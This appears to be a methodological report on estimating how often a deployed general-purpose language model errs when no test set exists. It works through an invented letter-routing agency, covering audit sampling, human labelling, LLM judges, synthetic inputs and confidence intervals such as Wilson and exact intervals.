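# Evaluating a general-purpose model on a narrow task without labelled data

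## The problem: a model in use and no test set for its task

A general-purpose language model is an AI system that can do many kinds of work, such as sorting letters, summarising contracts or answering questions about tax forms. An organisation can set it to a new task by writing instructions, called a prompt. Evaluating the model on that task means finding out how often its answers are wrong. This normally requires a test set, which is a collection of inputs from the task with answers that people have checked. Many organisations now run models on tasks that have no test set. They still need to know how often the model is wrong and whether that is acceptable, and they need to notice if it gets worse.

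### Where test sets used to come from

Until a few years ago, teams got a test set as part of building a model. A team that wanted a program to sort letters had to train one, which took thousands of letters labelled with the right answers. The team kept some of those letters out of the training and tested the program on them afterwards.

*AI Appeals Processor* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a typical case, a commercial system that sorts letters from Russian citizens into complaints, applications and proposals. Government operators had labelled 10,000 letters during their ordinary work, and three experts then checked and corrected the labels. Beskorovainyi trained the models on 7,000 letters, used 1,500 to decide when to stop training, and kept the last 1,500 for a single final test. The best model classified 82% of those correctly, compared with 67% for individual operators.

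A general-purpose model does not need to be trained for the task, so a project no longer has to collect the letters for training. It still needs checked answers. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) point out that prompting saves researchers in their field from training a separate model for each task, but they still have to define their categories and obtain reference answers. A project can now go live without anyone having done either.

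Many teams put a model into use without a test set for its task. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had put AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often using other software) into production or pilot use. Fourteen of the teams used off-the-shelf models with no further training. Fifteen had no set of tasks with expected outputs, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials of one version against another. The teams gave practical reasons. In regulated fields there was no public data, and two teams had spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team's product differed so much from client to client that no single test set would fit. An insurance team learned of mistakes only after a payment or a patient's approval had gone wrong. The researchers found many of the teams through their own contacts,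 so fifteen in twenty should not be read as an industry-wide rate. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) similarly reports that people who build products on language models rely on their own intuition, user feedback and expert opinion.

An unmeasured error rate can be very high without anyone noticing. Lucca (2026), in *Measure Before You Train*, studied an email assistant that had been sorting one person's inbox every day. The assistant itself had assigned each email's stored type, so counting the types could not reveal an error. The inbox's owner labelled 231 emails, and the stored type was right for 28% of them. Always guessing the most common type would have been right for 57%. Lucca deliberately drew emails from every stored type instead of taking them as they came, so 28% is not the assistant's true accuracy. Reweighting the sample to match the mix of stored types in the real inbox lowered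 the figure to 13%.

### What the held-back data did

A team that trained a model used the checked examples it kept out of training for three purposes. A team that only writes a prompt has to achieve each of them another way.

The most obvious use of a test set is to estimate the error rate. This works only if the examples played no part in building the system, since a system adjusted to do well on certain cases will look better on those than on others. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of engineering tasks for AI agents, the three strongest models tested on both visible and hidden cases scored 64 on the cases they could see while working and 48 on the hidden ones. On five tasks whose visible cases resembled the hidden ones, the gap was at most 3.1 points. But one software attempt in seven passed every visible check and then scored zero on the hidden cases. Someone who keeps revising a prompt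 by trying it on the same thirty letters runs the same risk, even though no training takes place.

Held-back data also let a team set thresholds. Many systems give a score with each answer, and the team must choose the score below which a person takes over. Without examples whose answers are known, the team can't measure how many mistakes a given threshold lets through. In Lucca's study, a small classifier trained on the owner's labels missed 18% of the emails that needed a reply or a task. A threshold chosen by weighing the harm of a missed email against the harm of a needless alert cut this to 10%, or 7 emails out of 68.

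Finally, the test set provided a baseline for later comparison. If a model scored 82% at launch, the team can run the same test next year, or after a change of model, and see whether the score has changed. Users of general-purpose models badly need this baseline because the supplier may replace the model. Pan and colleagues found teams whose prompts and checks fitted one version so closely that a newer model could break the system, and some kept the old version running alongside the new one.

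A baseline is useful only if the later measurement is made the same way. Beskorovainyi's agency deployed a model that had scored 78% on the test letters. Later, operators checked a batch of letters from the live stream and judged more than 95% of the classifications correct. Beskorovainyi warns against reading the difference as a large improvement. The live letters were not from the original collection, the developers had retrained the model in between, and the operators could see the system's answer while they judged it.

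### No labels, or no inputs at all

"No test data" can describe two situations that call for different remedies. An organisation that already receives letters has plenty of inputs but no verdicts on the model's answers. It can get some by drawing letters at random and paying qualified people to check the model's answers against them.

An organisation that has not yet opened its service has no letters either, so it must borrow inputs from a similar service, write them by hand or have a model invent them. In *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), a group of language models writes test questions from a description of the task, answers them and grades the answers. The method aims to rank candidate models, and where true answers were available for comparison, its ranking of thirteen models came very close to the correct one. Estimating a model's error rate this way is harder, because the rate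 is measured on invented letters and nobody can tell how much real letters differ from them until some arrive.

### Why a benchmark score does not give the error rate

Every well-known model comes with scores on public benchmarks, which are shared test sets that anyone can use to compare models. A model's error rate depends on its instructions, its inputs and the rule for what counts as wrong, and a benchmark usually differs from the agency's task in all three. A benchmark score of 95% therefore doesn't mean that the model will misroute one letter in twenty.

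Tichý and colleagues ran 48 models on nine tasks of labelling English text, and the same model could do well on one and badly on the next. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, scored above 90% at sorting a certain kind of clause into types. At deciding whether ambiguous Old English nouns were singular or plural, it scored 61%. A model's general standing was not a safe guide either. Two of the most capable models available, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were so expensive that the researchers tried them on only one task, classifying uses of the word "like", and there both came behind the much cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash. (That task had 115 examples, so small differences on it mean little.)

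A model's measured accuracy depends on the mix of inputs, even when the task stays the same. When Lucca reweighted the labelled emails to match the real inbox's mix of stored types, the accuracy of every model that worked from instructions alone rose by 4 to 10 points, although the models' answers had not changed.

Benchmarks are more useful for choosing between models than for predicting how often one of them will fail. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for German public administration from public datasets and their own internal ones, and checked what the internal data added for 39 models. Adding it shifted the scores of 30 models on summarising documents, and of 23 on answering questions, by more than chance would explain. The order of the models changed much less. The rank correlation between the versions with and without the internal data, where 1 means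 an identical order, was 0.91 for summarising and 0.88 for question answering. The researchers conclude that public data is already a reliable basis for comparing models. This is probably a little generous, because models still moved by about four places on average, and the full version contains the public data too, so the two orders were bound to agree to some extent.

Other studies find that even the order carries over only sometimes:

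- *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites results for AI agents on public and then on hidden tests. For planning, the rank correlation was 0.69, and hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average. For carrying out the plans there was no detectable relation between the two orders, though only 13 entries were available to compare.
- Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, asked whether tests of common sense predict performance on eight related tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or following what a character falsely believes. Across 23 older open models, the prediction was strong and consistent for two of the eight.
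- Apartsin and Aperstein ranked models in four specialised domains, and three different models came first. Their rankings rest on grades from other models, with no human check in those domains.

A good general score is still a reason to shortlist a model. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that the risk of a language model's labels leading researchers to a wrong conclusion averaged about 30% for models that scored above 50% on MMLU-Pro, a popular test of general knowledge and reasoning. The risk approached 50% for models that scored below 20%. But the study also found that small changes in the wording of a prompt could change the results drastically, and a benchmark score does not account for the agency's wording.

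A benchmark closer to the task would help, if one existed. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents for tests that used realistic public-sector tasks and also reported cost and fairness. No benchmark met all their criteria. They describe the size of the gap between benchmark results and real use as unknown, so an agency about to deploy a model cannot simply subtract a few points from the published score to be safe.

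### The letter-routing example and the basic terms

Suppose a public agency receives 20,000 letters a month and uses a general-purpose model to route each one to a department. The agency and all its numbers are invented, and this report uses the same numbers for every method.

Each letter is an input, and the department the model picks for it is an output. The month's 20,000 outputs are the pool. A human label is a qualified person's verdict that an output is right or wrong under a written rule, for instance that the letter must go to the department responsible for its main request. The error rate is the share of outputs in the pool that are wrong under the rule. It has a definite value, but nobody knows it because nobody has read all 20,000 letters.

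The agency can read some of the outputs. It draws a simple random sample of 400, in which every output in the pool has the same chance of selection. People label these 400 outputs, called the audit sample, and find 32 wrong and 368 right.

An estimate from a sample can be wrong in two ways. One is bias, a tendency to err repeatedly in the same direction. If the agency had checked only letters that departments sent back, it would have greatly overestimated the error rate, and checking ten times as many returned letters would not have helped. Beskorovainyi's operators saw the system's answer before they judged it, which may have biased them the other way, towards agreeing with it.

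The other is random variation between samples. A second random sample of 400 would probably not contain exactly 32 errors. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one such sample to another, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A confidence interval expresses this variation as a range. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Beskorovainyi gives an interval of 80.0% to 83.9% for the best model's score of 82% on 1,500 letters. The choice of procedure matters more when the sample is small. Many researchers skip this step. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

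Labelling by people is slow and expensive, so the agency also uses a judge, a language model that takes a letter and the chosen department and classifies the choice as right or wrong. The judge flags the outputs it classifies as wrong, and the share it flags is the flag rate. Judges also make mistakes, some of them systematic. To measure how many, the agency runs its judge on the 400 outputs that people have already labelled and compares the judge's labels with theirs.

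| | People say wrong | People say right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags as wrong | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| Judge does not flag | 8 | 350 | 358 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

Two rates describe the judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly wrong outputs that the judge flags, and it comes from the first column of numbers. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly right outputs that the judge flags, and it comes from the second column. A "positive" is an output that the judge calls wrong, just as a positive medical test is one that finds the problem. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms the same way, also for a small set labelled by humans and a much larger set labelled only by a judge.

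Subtracting the second rate from the first gives Youden's J:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect judge has a J of 1. If the judge flags right outputs at the same rate as wrong ones, J is 0 and a flag carries no information. J is a better guide than the number of times the judge and the people agree. In the table they agree on 374 of 400 outputs, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree with the people on 368 and have a J of 0.

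Finally, the agency runs the judge over the month's whole pool of 20,000 outputs, and the judge flags 2,000. For 19,600 of the 20,000, the agency has only the judge's verdict.

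## Finding inputs to test and getting reliable human labels

The agency's people found 32 wrong outputs among 400, an error rate of 8%. That figure depends on which letters were in the sample and whether people judged the outputs correctly. Both the sampling and the judging can introduce errors that a larger sample doesn't fix.

### Where the inputs come from

An error rate measured on inputs from one population can be far off for another. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people ask an AI shop assistant for help with jobs such as returning an order. The assistant succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with American speakers of Standard American English and on 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, although both groups drew on the same tasks.

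Archived records are usually the easiest inputs to get. A test on last year's letters gives the error rate only for the letters from that year that were kept. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) took two of the test sets in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* from questions that people had asked a software company's internal assistants. For one set, an expert first removed the questions that were irrelevant or made no sense. That is reasonable when comparing systems, but a live assistant has to deal with those questions too. An archive may also record where each letter finally went, but those records are doubtful as labels because staff make many mistakes too, as the operators at Beskorovainyi's agency did.

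In a shadow run, the model answers live inputs, but staff keep routing the letters as before without using its answers. The error rate therefore reflects current, unfiltered letters, and the model's mistakes don't affect citizens. A shadow run in July will still miss the rush before a December deadline. Shadow runs also work badly for conversations, because a user's second message depends on the answer to the first.

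Experts can write test cases for a service that has not opened yet, or for events too rare to turn up in a sample, such as a letter containing a threat. If the model fails 6 of 50 such cases, that doesn't imply that 12% of real letters will go wrong, because the experts wrote the cases instead of sampling them from real letters. It makes more sense to examine the six failures one by one.

### Inputs written by a model

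A language model can write thousands of test letters in an afternoon, but the error rate then describes performance on the letters that model writes from that prompt, which may differ from real ones. Several research groups have compared results on generated and real inputs, and found generated inputs more reliable for ranking systems than for predicting their scores on real inputs.

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) is a collection of 62,899 model-written documents with library subject labels. Bommarito ranked 24 models that turn text into numbers for sorting and searching. The ranking on the model-written documents had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the ranking on passages from real books, and 0.77 with the ranking on real catalogue records. But scores were much higher on the model-written documents. When Bommarito trained the same simple classifier separately on each collection and tested it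 on other documents from that collection, it scored 0.88 out of 1 on the model-written documents, 0.51 on the book passages and 0.56 on the catalogue records. One reason is that 19% of the model-written documents contained the name of their own subject in the first 200 words, compared with 6% of the book passages. Deleting such words lowered the scores of the 21 models tested this way by only about three points on average, so most of the gap must have other causes.

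Van Elburg and colleagues studied systems that look up documents and answer questions from them. On four datasets, they compared about 100 human questions with 100 that GPT-4o wrote from the documents. When they changed only how the system retrieved text, the four versions ranked similarly on both sets of questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 on one measure of answer quality. When they changed the language model instead, the rankings often differed and were sometimes reversed. The systems did consistently worse on the human questions, which were often vaguer.

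Majurski and Matuszek (2025) report the most favourable result in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. They had models write questions about the same passages that human question writers had used, and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two sets and a correlation of 0.74 between the accuracy scores. However, a model had rewritten most of the human questions so that they made sense without the passage, which probably made the two sets more alike.

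Generated inputs can be easier or harder than natural ones, so a model's score on them isn't a reliable upper limit on its performance on natural inputs. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) found that generated versions of two reading tests were easier for models than the human-written originals. But in *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), 13 models averaged 0.83 for faithfulness on 27 natural cases and 0.68 on 282 synthetic ones, while their scores on the main measures were about the same on both sets.

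Testing a chatbot this way requires a simulated user as well as a first message. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with some. The simulated customers tended to be polite and to give every detail at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the messages people wrote. When the researchers instructed one model to behave more like the people in their study, it resembled them less overall. The choice of simulator also affects the agent's success rate, which went from 67% to 76% when Seshadri and colleagues changed only the simulated user.

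The model under test should not write its own test. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) describes how a generated test set can inflate the score of the model that wrote it, and experiments in *Silencer* (2025) traced this bias to several causes. Generated material can also make a judge look better than it is. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that judges were substantially better at grading synthetic maths solutions than real students' work. An agency without any letters can still use generated ones to find faults in its prompt before the agency opens, but it should not quote an error rate from them.

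### Writing the error rule and trying it out

Suppose a letter asks for a parking permit and also complains about a fine. The agency's rule sends the letter to the department responsible for its main request, but two labellers may disagree about which request that is. The rule needs to cover such cases, perhaps by accepting either department when neither request is clearly the main one.

The choice of rule can change the error rate a lot. In the customer-service tasks that Zhou and colleagues used, a conversation passes only if the agent leaves the shop's or airline's database in exactly the expected state. The people playing the customers judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and a third of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. It's not obvious that either side was right, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the shop's policy forbids. An organisation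 has to decide whose standard to use before labelling starts.

Even then, people change their minds as they label. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs with a tool that used the grades to choose automatic checks. Most of them graded lists of names of people, companies and so on that the model had picked out from tweets. Participants added new criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them first failed any list that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to accept any list made up mostly of proper nouns. One participant twice failed an output only because they had failed similar ones before. The researchers call all this criteria drift, and they argue that nobody can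 settle the criteria completely without looking at outputs.

The proper-noun case is the most worrying of these because the graders relaxed their standard after seeing the model's outputs. That would have lowered the measured error rate even though the model had not improved.

In a pilot, labellers work through a batch of outputs, argue about them and rewrite the rule. They start on the audit sample only once the rule is final. If the rule changes after that, someone must relabel the earlier outputs, or the sample will mix two definitions of an error. The pilot outputs should also stay out of the audit sample, particularly if the agency uses them to improve its judge's instructions. Arawjo found that evaluation tools rarely separate the labels used to tune a judge from those used to check it.

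One of Shankar's participants thought everybody should look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. That may be too few. In a similar process, Gill and colleagues revised the instructions for a model that wrote test questions until all 16 questions in a small sample were valid. In a sample of 100, only 88.7% were valid. If that was the true share, a sample of 16 would be perfect by luck about one time in seven, and revising until they got a good result gave the researchers more chances to get a lucky sample.

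### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Careful people who have read the same rule will still disagree about some letters. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how such disagreement affects the choice of a judge. They compared making people pick one answer, as labelling forms usually do, with letting them tick every answer they consider reasonable.

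In one experiment, researchers used online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data did not distinguish "not toxic" from "hard to say", so the researchers assumed that 30% of the people who gave one of these answers would also have accepted "toxic". They then compared five models as judges. The usual method is to choose the judge that agrees most often with the majority of human raters. That judge made the same decision as people about whether to block a comment only 55% of the time, while another judge did so 84% of the time. This result depends on the assumed percentage, and at 20% or below the usual method picked the best judge. The final version of the work covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports that judges chosen in the usual way performed up to 31% worse.

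Guerdan and colleagues also ran simulations, in which collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. But a single rating did as well as three if the form had a separate answer for cases where both verdicts were reasonable. The agency can easily add a box for "either department would do" and say in the rule whether such outputs count as right.

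### Labelling twice and hiding the judge's verdict

Having two people label the same outputs independently shows how much the result depends on who does the labelling. Suppose two people each label the agency's 400 outputs, and each calls 32 wrong. They agree on 380 outputs, calling 22 wrong and 358 right.

Agreement of 95% sounds excellent, but two people who each called 8% of outputs wrong at random would agree on most of them too. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

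kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.08² + 0.92², or 0.853, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For comparison, two experts in *EnterpriseRAG* reached 0.73 on one measure.

The 20 disputed outputs affect the error rate more than the kappa suggests. The error rate is 5.5% (22 out of 400) if an output counts as wrong only when both people say so, and 10.5% (42 out of 400) if one person's judgment is enough. Usually a third person reads the disputed letters and decides. If that person calls 10 of the 20 wrong, the error rate is 8% (32 out of 400). The third person should also write down the reasons, because several disputes about the same kind of letter probably mean that the rule has a gap. High agreement doesn't guarantee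 accuracy, since two people who misunderstand the rule in the same way will still agree.

Labellers should not see the judge's verdict before they give their own. The agency needs their labels to measure how often the judge is mistaken, and a labeller who has just read the judge's explanation may well agree with it. Agreeing with a mistaken verdict makes the judge seem more accurate than it is. Shankar and colleagues cite several studies showing that people tend to trust AI systems too much. Mixing flagged and unflagged letters in a random order also helps, so that labellers can't guess which are which.

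The deployed model's answer can influence people too. In one of van Elburg's datasets, the expert produced the reference answers by editing the assistant's existing answers. The agency can avoid this by asking labellers to name the right department before they see the model's choice.

Rechecking only the outputs on which the people and the judge disagree saves time, but it favours the judge. Some of the disagreements will turn into agreements, while cases where the people and the judge made the same mistake go unchecked, so the judge's measured accuracy can only go up.

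### What labelling mistakes do to a low error rate

Statistical methods for evaluation often treat the human label as the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines the true label as the verdict of an "expensive oracle", such as a human expert. But human labellers get tired and misread letters. When the model makes few errors, even a few labelling mistakes can badly distort the result, because there are so many correct outputs that could be mislabelled as errors.

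Let e be the true error rate, f the share of right outputs that labellers wrongly fail, and m the share of wrong outputs that they wrongly pass. Then:

measured error rate = e × (1 − m) + (1 − e) × f

Suppose the true error rate is 3% and labellers catch every error but wrongly fail 2% of correct outputs. The measured rate is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02, which is 4.9%. In a sample of 400, labellers would correctly fail 12 outputs and wrongly fail about 8 of the other 388. About two in five of the reported errors would be labelling mistakes. Labelling 4,000 outputs would not remove this bias. The same rate of labelling mistakes matters much less when model errors are common, since a true rate of 30% would be measured as 31.4%.

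The agency's 8% could be too high for the same reason. If its final labels still wrongly marked 2% of correct outputs as failures and missed no errors, the true error rate would be (0.08 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 6.1%.

The easiest remedy is to have a second person reread every output that the labellers marked wrong. In the 3% example, that means rereading 20 letters instead of 400. This won't find the errors that the labellers passed. If they passed 10% of the wrong outputs, a perfect reread of the failures would bring the measured rate down to 2.7%, slightly below the true rate. So the second reader should also get a random sample of passed outputs, without being told which are which. The sample gives a rough idea of how many errors the labellers missed, and it stops the reader from assuming that every letter was marked wrong.

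### Corrections and complaints from users

Departments return misrouted letters, and citizens complain when nobody answers. These corrections require no extra labelling work and keep coming for as long as the service runs. But they cover only the mistakes that somebody noticed and reported. A citizen whose letter went to the wrong department may notice only that the reply was slow. Even when a survey asked them directly, customers in Zhou and colleagues' study often said they were satisfied with conversations that had failed under the official rule.

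Suppose that 8% of the agency's 20,000 monthly letters, or 1,600, go to the wrong department. Departments return 30% of these, or 480, along with 92 correctly routed letters. Counting returns would give an error rate of 2.9%. The next month the departments are busy and return only 15% of the misrouted letters, along with another 92 correctly routed ones. Returns fall to 332 and the apparent error rate falls to 1.7%, although the model still misroutes 8% of letters.

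The audit sample can show how incomplete the returns are. If departments had sent back 10 of its 32 misrouted letters, the agency could estimate that returns catch roughly a third of errors, though with so few letters the estimate would be very uncertain. The agency would also see which kinds of misrouted letter departments never return. For example, a department that can deal with almost anything may answer letters that belonged elsewhere instead of sending them back.

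Returned letters are still a good source of examples for the pilot and for the experts' list of difficult cases. But they're a poor way to measure the judge, because busy people are likely to notice only the obvious mistakes, and a judge that catches those may miss the rest.

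## Measuring the error rate from a small random sample

A carefully labelled random audit sample is enough to estimate the error rate, without a judge or any assumptions about how the model fails. Methods that add a judge, or choose which outputs to label more cleverly, take more work and are worth it only if they give a narrower range from the same number of labels without missing the true rate more often. The estimate from the 400 labels alone is therefore the baseline for those methods.

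### The standard error

Each label is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average of the labels, written p̂, is the share of wrong outputs in the sample. For the agency, p̂ is 32/400, or 0.08.

If the true error rate in the pool is p, a randomly drawn label equals 1 with probability p. Its variance, the average squared distance from its mean, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent labels add up, so the sum of n labels has a variance of n × p(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

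standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Nobody knows p, so the usual shortcut is to use p̂ instead. For the agency this gives √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400), or about 1.4 percentage points. (The agency never draws the same letter twice, so its labels are not quite independent, but with 400 letters out of 20,000 this changes the standard error by only 1%. A sample of 400 would say almost as much about a pool of two million.)

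The simplest 95% interval, called the Wald interval, runs from 1.96 standard errors below p̂ to 1.96 above it, because 95% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its centre. Here the interval is 5.3% to 10.7%. If the labellers had found no errors, the estimated standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 0% to 0%, which would wrongly imply that the agency could be certain the model makes no errors.

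### Wilson and exact intervals

The Wilson interval avoids this by not treating p̂ as the true rate. It contains every value of p for which the observed 8% lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that p. Solving for the two ends gives:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 32 wrong outputs in 400, the interval is 5.7% to 11.1%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes the middle of the interval as the error rate after adding about four imaginary labels, half right and half wrong. Here, that gives 34 wrong in 404, or 8.4%. The imaginary labels have little effect in a sample of 400, but in a sample of 15 they stop the interval from shrinking to zero width.

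The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, replaces the bell curve with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors in n independent labels. The lower end, 5.5% for the agency, is the error rate at which a sample of 400 would have a 2.5% chance of containing 32 or more errors. The upper end, 11.1%, is the rate at which the sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing 32 or fewer. If the agency only cares how high the rate might be, it can use the whole 5% for the upper end, which gives a 95% upper bound of 10.6%.

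The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it's usually wider than it needs to be. Wilson intervals are a sensible default for reporting, and exact ones suit a contract or a regulator that requires a guarantee. Both account only for chance variation in the sample, not for labelling mistakes.

### How the range narrows with more labels

The table shows Wilson intervals for samples in which about 8% of outputs are wrong.

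| Labels | Wrong | 95% Wilson interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 1.8% to 21.3% | 19 points |
| 100 | 8 | 4.1% to 15.0% | 11 points |
| 400 | 32 | 5.7% to 11.1% | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 80 | 6.5% to 9.8% | 3 points |

Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many labels. The first hundred labels therefore narrow the interval far more than the last hundred. If an expert needs three minutes per letter, 400 labels take 20 hours and 1,000 take 50, and the extra 30 hours of labelling narrow the interval by about two points.

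### Simulations of samples under 100

Arawjo tested which methods give reliable intervals for samples of 15 to 100 items. For right-or-wrong results, Arawjo chose 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, generated 2,000 samples for each combination of pass rate and sample size, and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true rate. Arawjo also drew small samples from real models' results on large benchmarks and treated the full benchmark score as the true score.

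Wilson intervals contained the true rate 95.3% of the time on the simulated data and 95.8% on the real data. Their worst result for any combination was 90.8%. Exact intervals averaged 97.6% and were about a tenth wider. Wald intervals averaged only 82.6%.

The standard bootstrap did no better than Wald, at 82.5%. This popular method repeatedly resamples the labels with replacement and calculates the error rate each time. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. With 15 labels, the interval contained the true rate 69% of the time, and with 100 labels, only 91%.

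The bootstrap is overconfident because it can only reuse the labels it has. If the true error rate is 2%, about 74% of samples of 15 will contain no errors. Resamples of those samples can't contain any either, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Samples with one or two errors have a milder version of the same problem, because if a sample contains too few errors, most of its resamples will too.

Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for a single pass rate and warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. For comparing two prompts on the same items, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, an adjusted Wald interval for paired results. For graded scores, such as 1 to 5, Arawjo recommends the logit-t interval, which is calculated on a transformed scale so that it can't extend past the lowest or highest score. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

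Other simulations support using Wilson intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, drew true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and found that, with 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian method that starts by treating every error rate as equally likely and then updates on the labels. Anglin also found that Wald and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate methods.

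The choice matters much less for the agency's 400 labels, where Wald and Wilson differ by less than half a point at either end.

### When no errors turn up

Suppose the labellers had found nothing wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly drawn outputs are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. After 400 labels without an error, the upper bound is about 0.75%. After 30 it is about 10%, so a developer who tries thirty letters and sees no mistakes can't exclude an error rate of 9%.

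Ruling out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 labels with no errors. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of finding no errors would be just over 5% with 298 labels and just under 5% with 299. If one label is wrong, the agency needs 473 labels in total to rule out 1%, and it has to plan for that in advance instead of adding labels until the result looks good.

### Rare severe errors

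A margin of error of four percentage points is useful for an error rate of 10% but not for one of 0.1%. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, therefore set the margin as a share of the error rate. For a margin of 40% of the rate, or 4 points at a rate of 10%, the Wald formula requires about 220 labels at an error rate of 10%, 2,400 at 1% and 24,000 at 0.1%.

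McGrath and Burke also consider planning for a fixed margin of 4 points when the true rate is 1%. The formula gives a sample of only 24 labels, and the resulting 95% Wald interval contains the true rate just 21% of the time, because 79% of such samples contain no errors and produce an interval of zero width. When they chose the sample size to suit the rate, the common intervals performed fairly similarly, so having enough errors in the sample matters more than which formula is used.

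Suppose that 20 of the agency's 20,000 monthly outputs are severe errors, such as an urgent child-protection report sent to the parks department. A random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 150 severe errors a month. Labelling more letters at random finds severe errors very slowly. Sampling risky letters at a higher rate, with a known probability of selecting each letter, can be much more efficient.

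### Small groups within the sample

An estimate for part of the pool uses only the labels from that part. Suppose 40 of the 400 letters are in a minority language and the model misroutes 5 of them. That is an error rate of 12.5%, compared with 7.5% for the other letters, but the interval for the 40 runs from 5.5% to 26.1%, so the model may be much worse in that language or no worse. The rule of three, when applied to part of the pool, also uses only that part's labels. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule applies to groups defined by age or sex.

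The judge's true positive rate is also estimated from a small group, because only wrong outputs count towards it. The agency's judge flagged 24 of the 32 wrong outputs, or 75%, with a Wilson interval of 58% to 87%. Describing this judge as "validated on 400 letters" makes the 75% sound more precise than it is.

Looking at many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose the agency has 20 departments, each with 20 letters in the sample, and the true error rate is 8% in each. There is a 77% chance that at least one department will show four or more errors, a rate of 20% or higher. The agency should draw a fresh sample from that department before concluding that its true error rate is higher.

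### Several outputs from one document or customer

The standard error formula assumes that each label adds new information. If a model misreads a contract and then answers ten questions about it, the ten answers may well all be wrong for the same reason. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of outputs per document or customer, and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same one. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If the agency picks 80 senders at random and labels five letters from each, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The effective sample size is then about 182 rather than 400, and the interval around 8% widens to between about 4.9% and 12.9%.

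The correction can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and models tend to get most of a rule's questions right or most of them wrong. The correlation between results on the same rule averaged 0.9. Thousands of questions were therefore worth about 130 independent ones, so the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy grew from 1.2 points to 7.5. Running the same prompt repeatedly has a similar effect. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, 2,400 outputs with 20 per prompt were worth only 407 independent ones.

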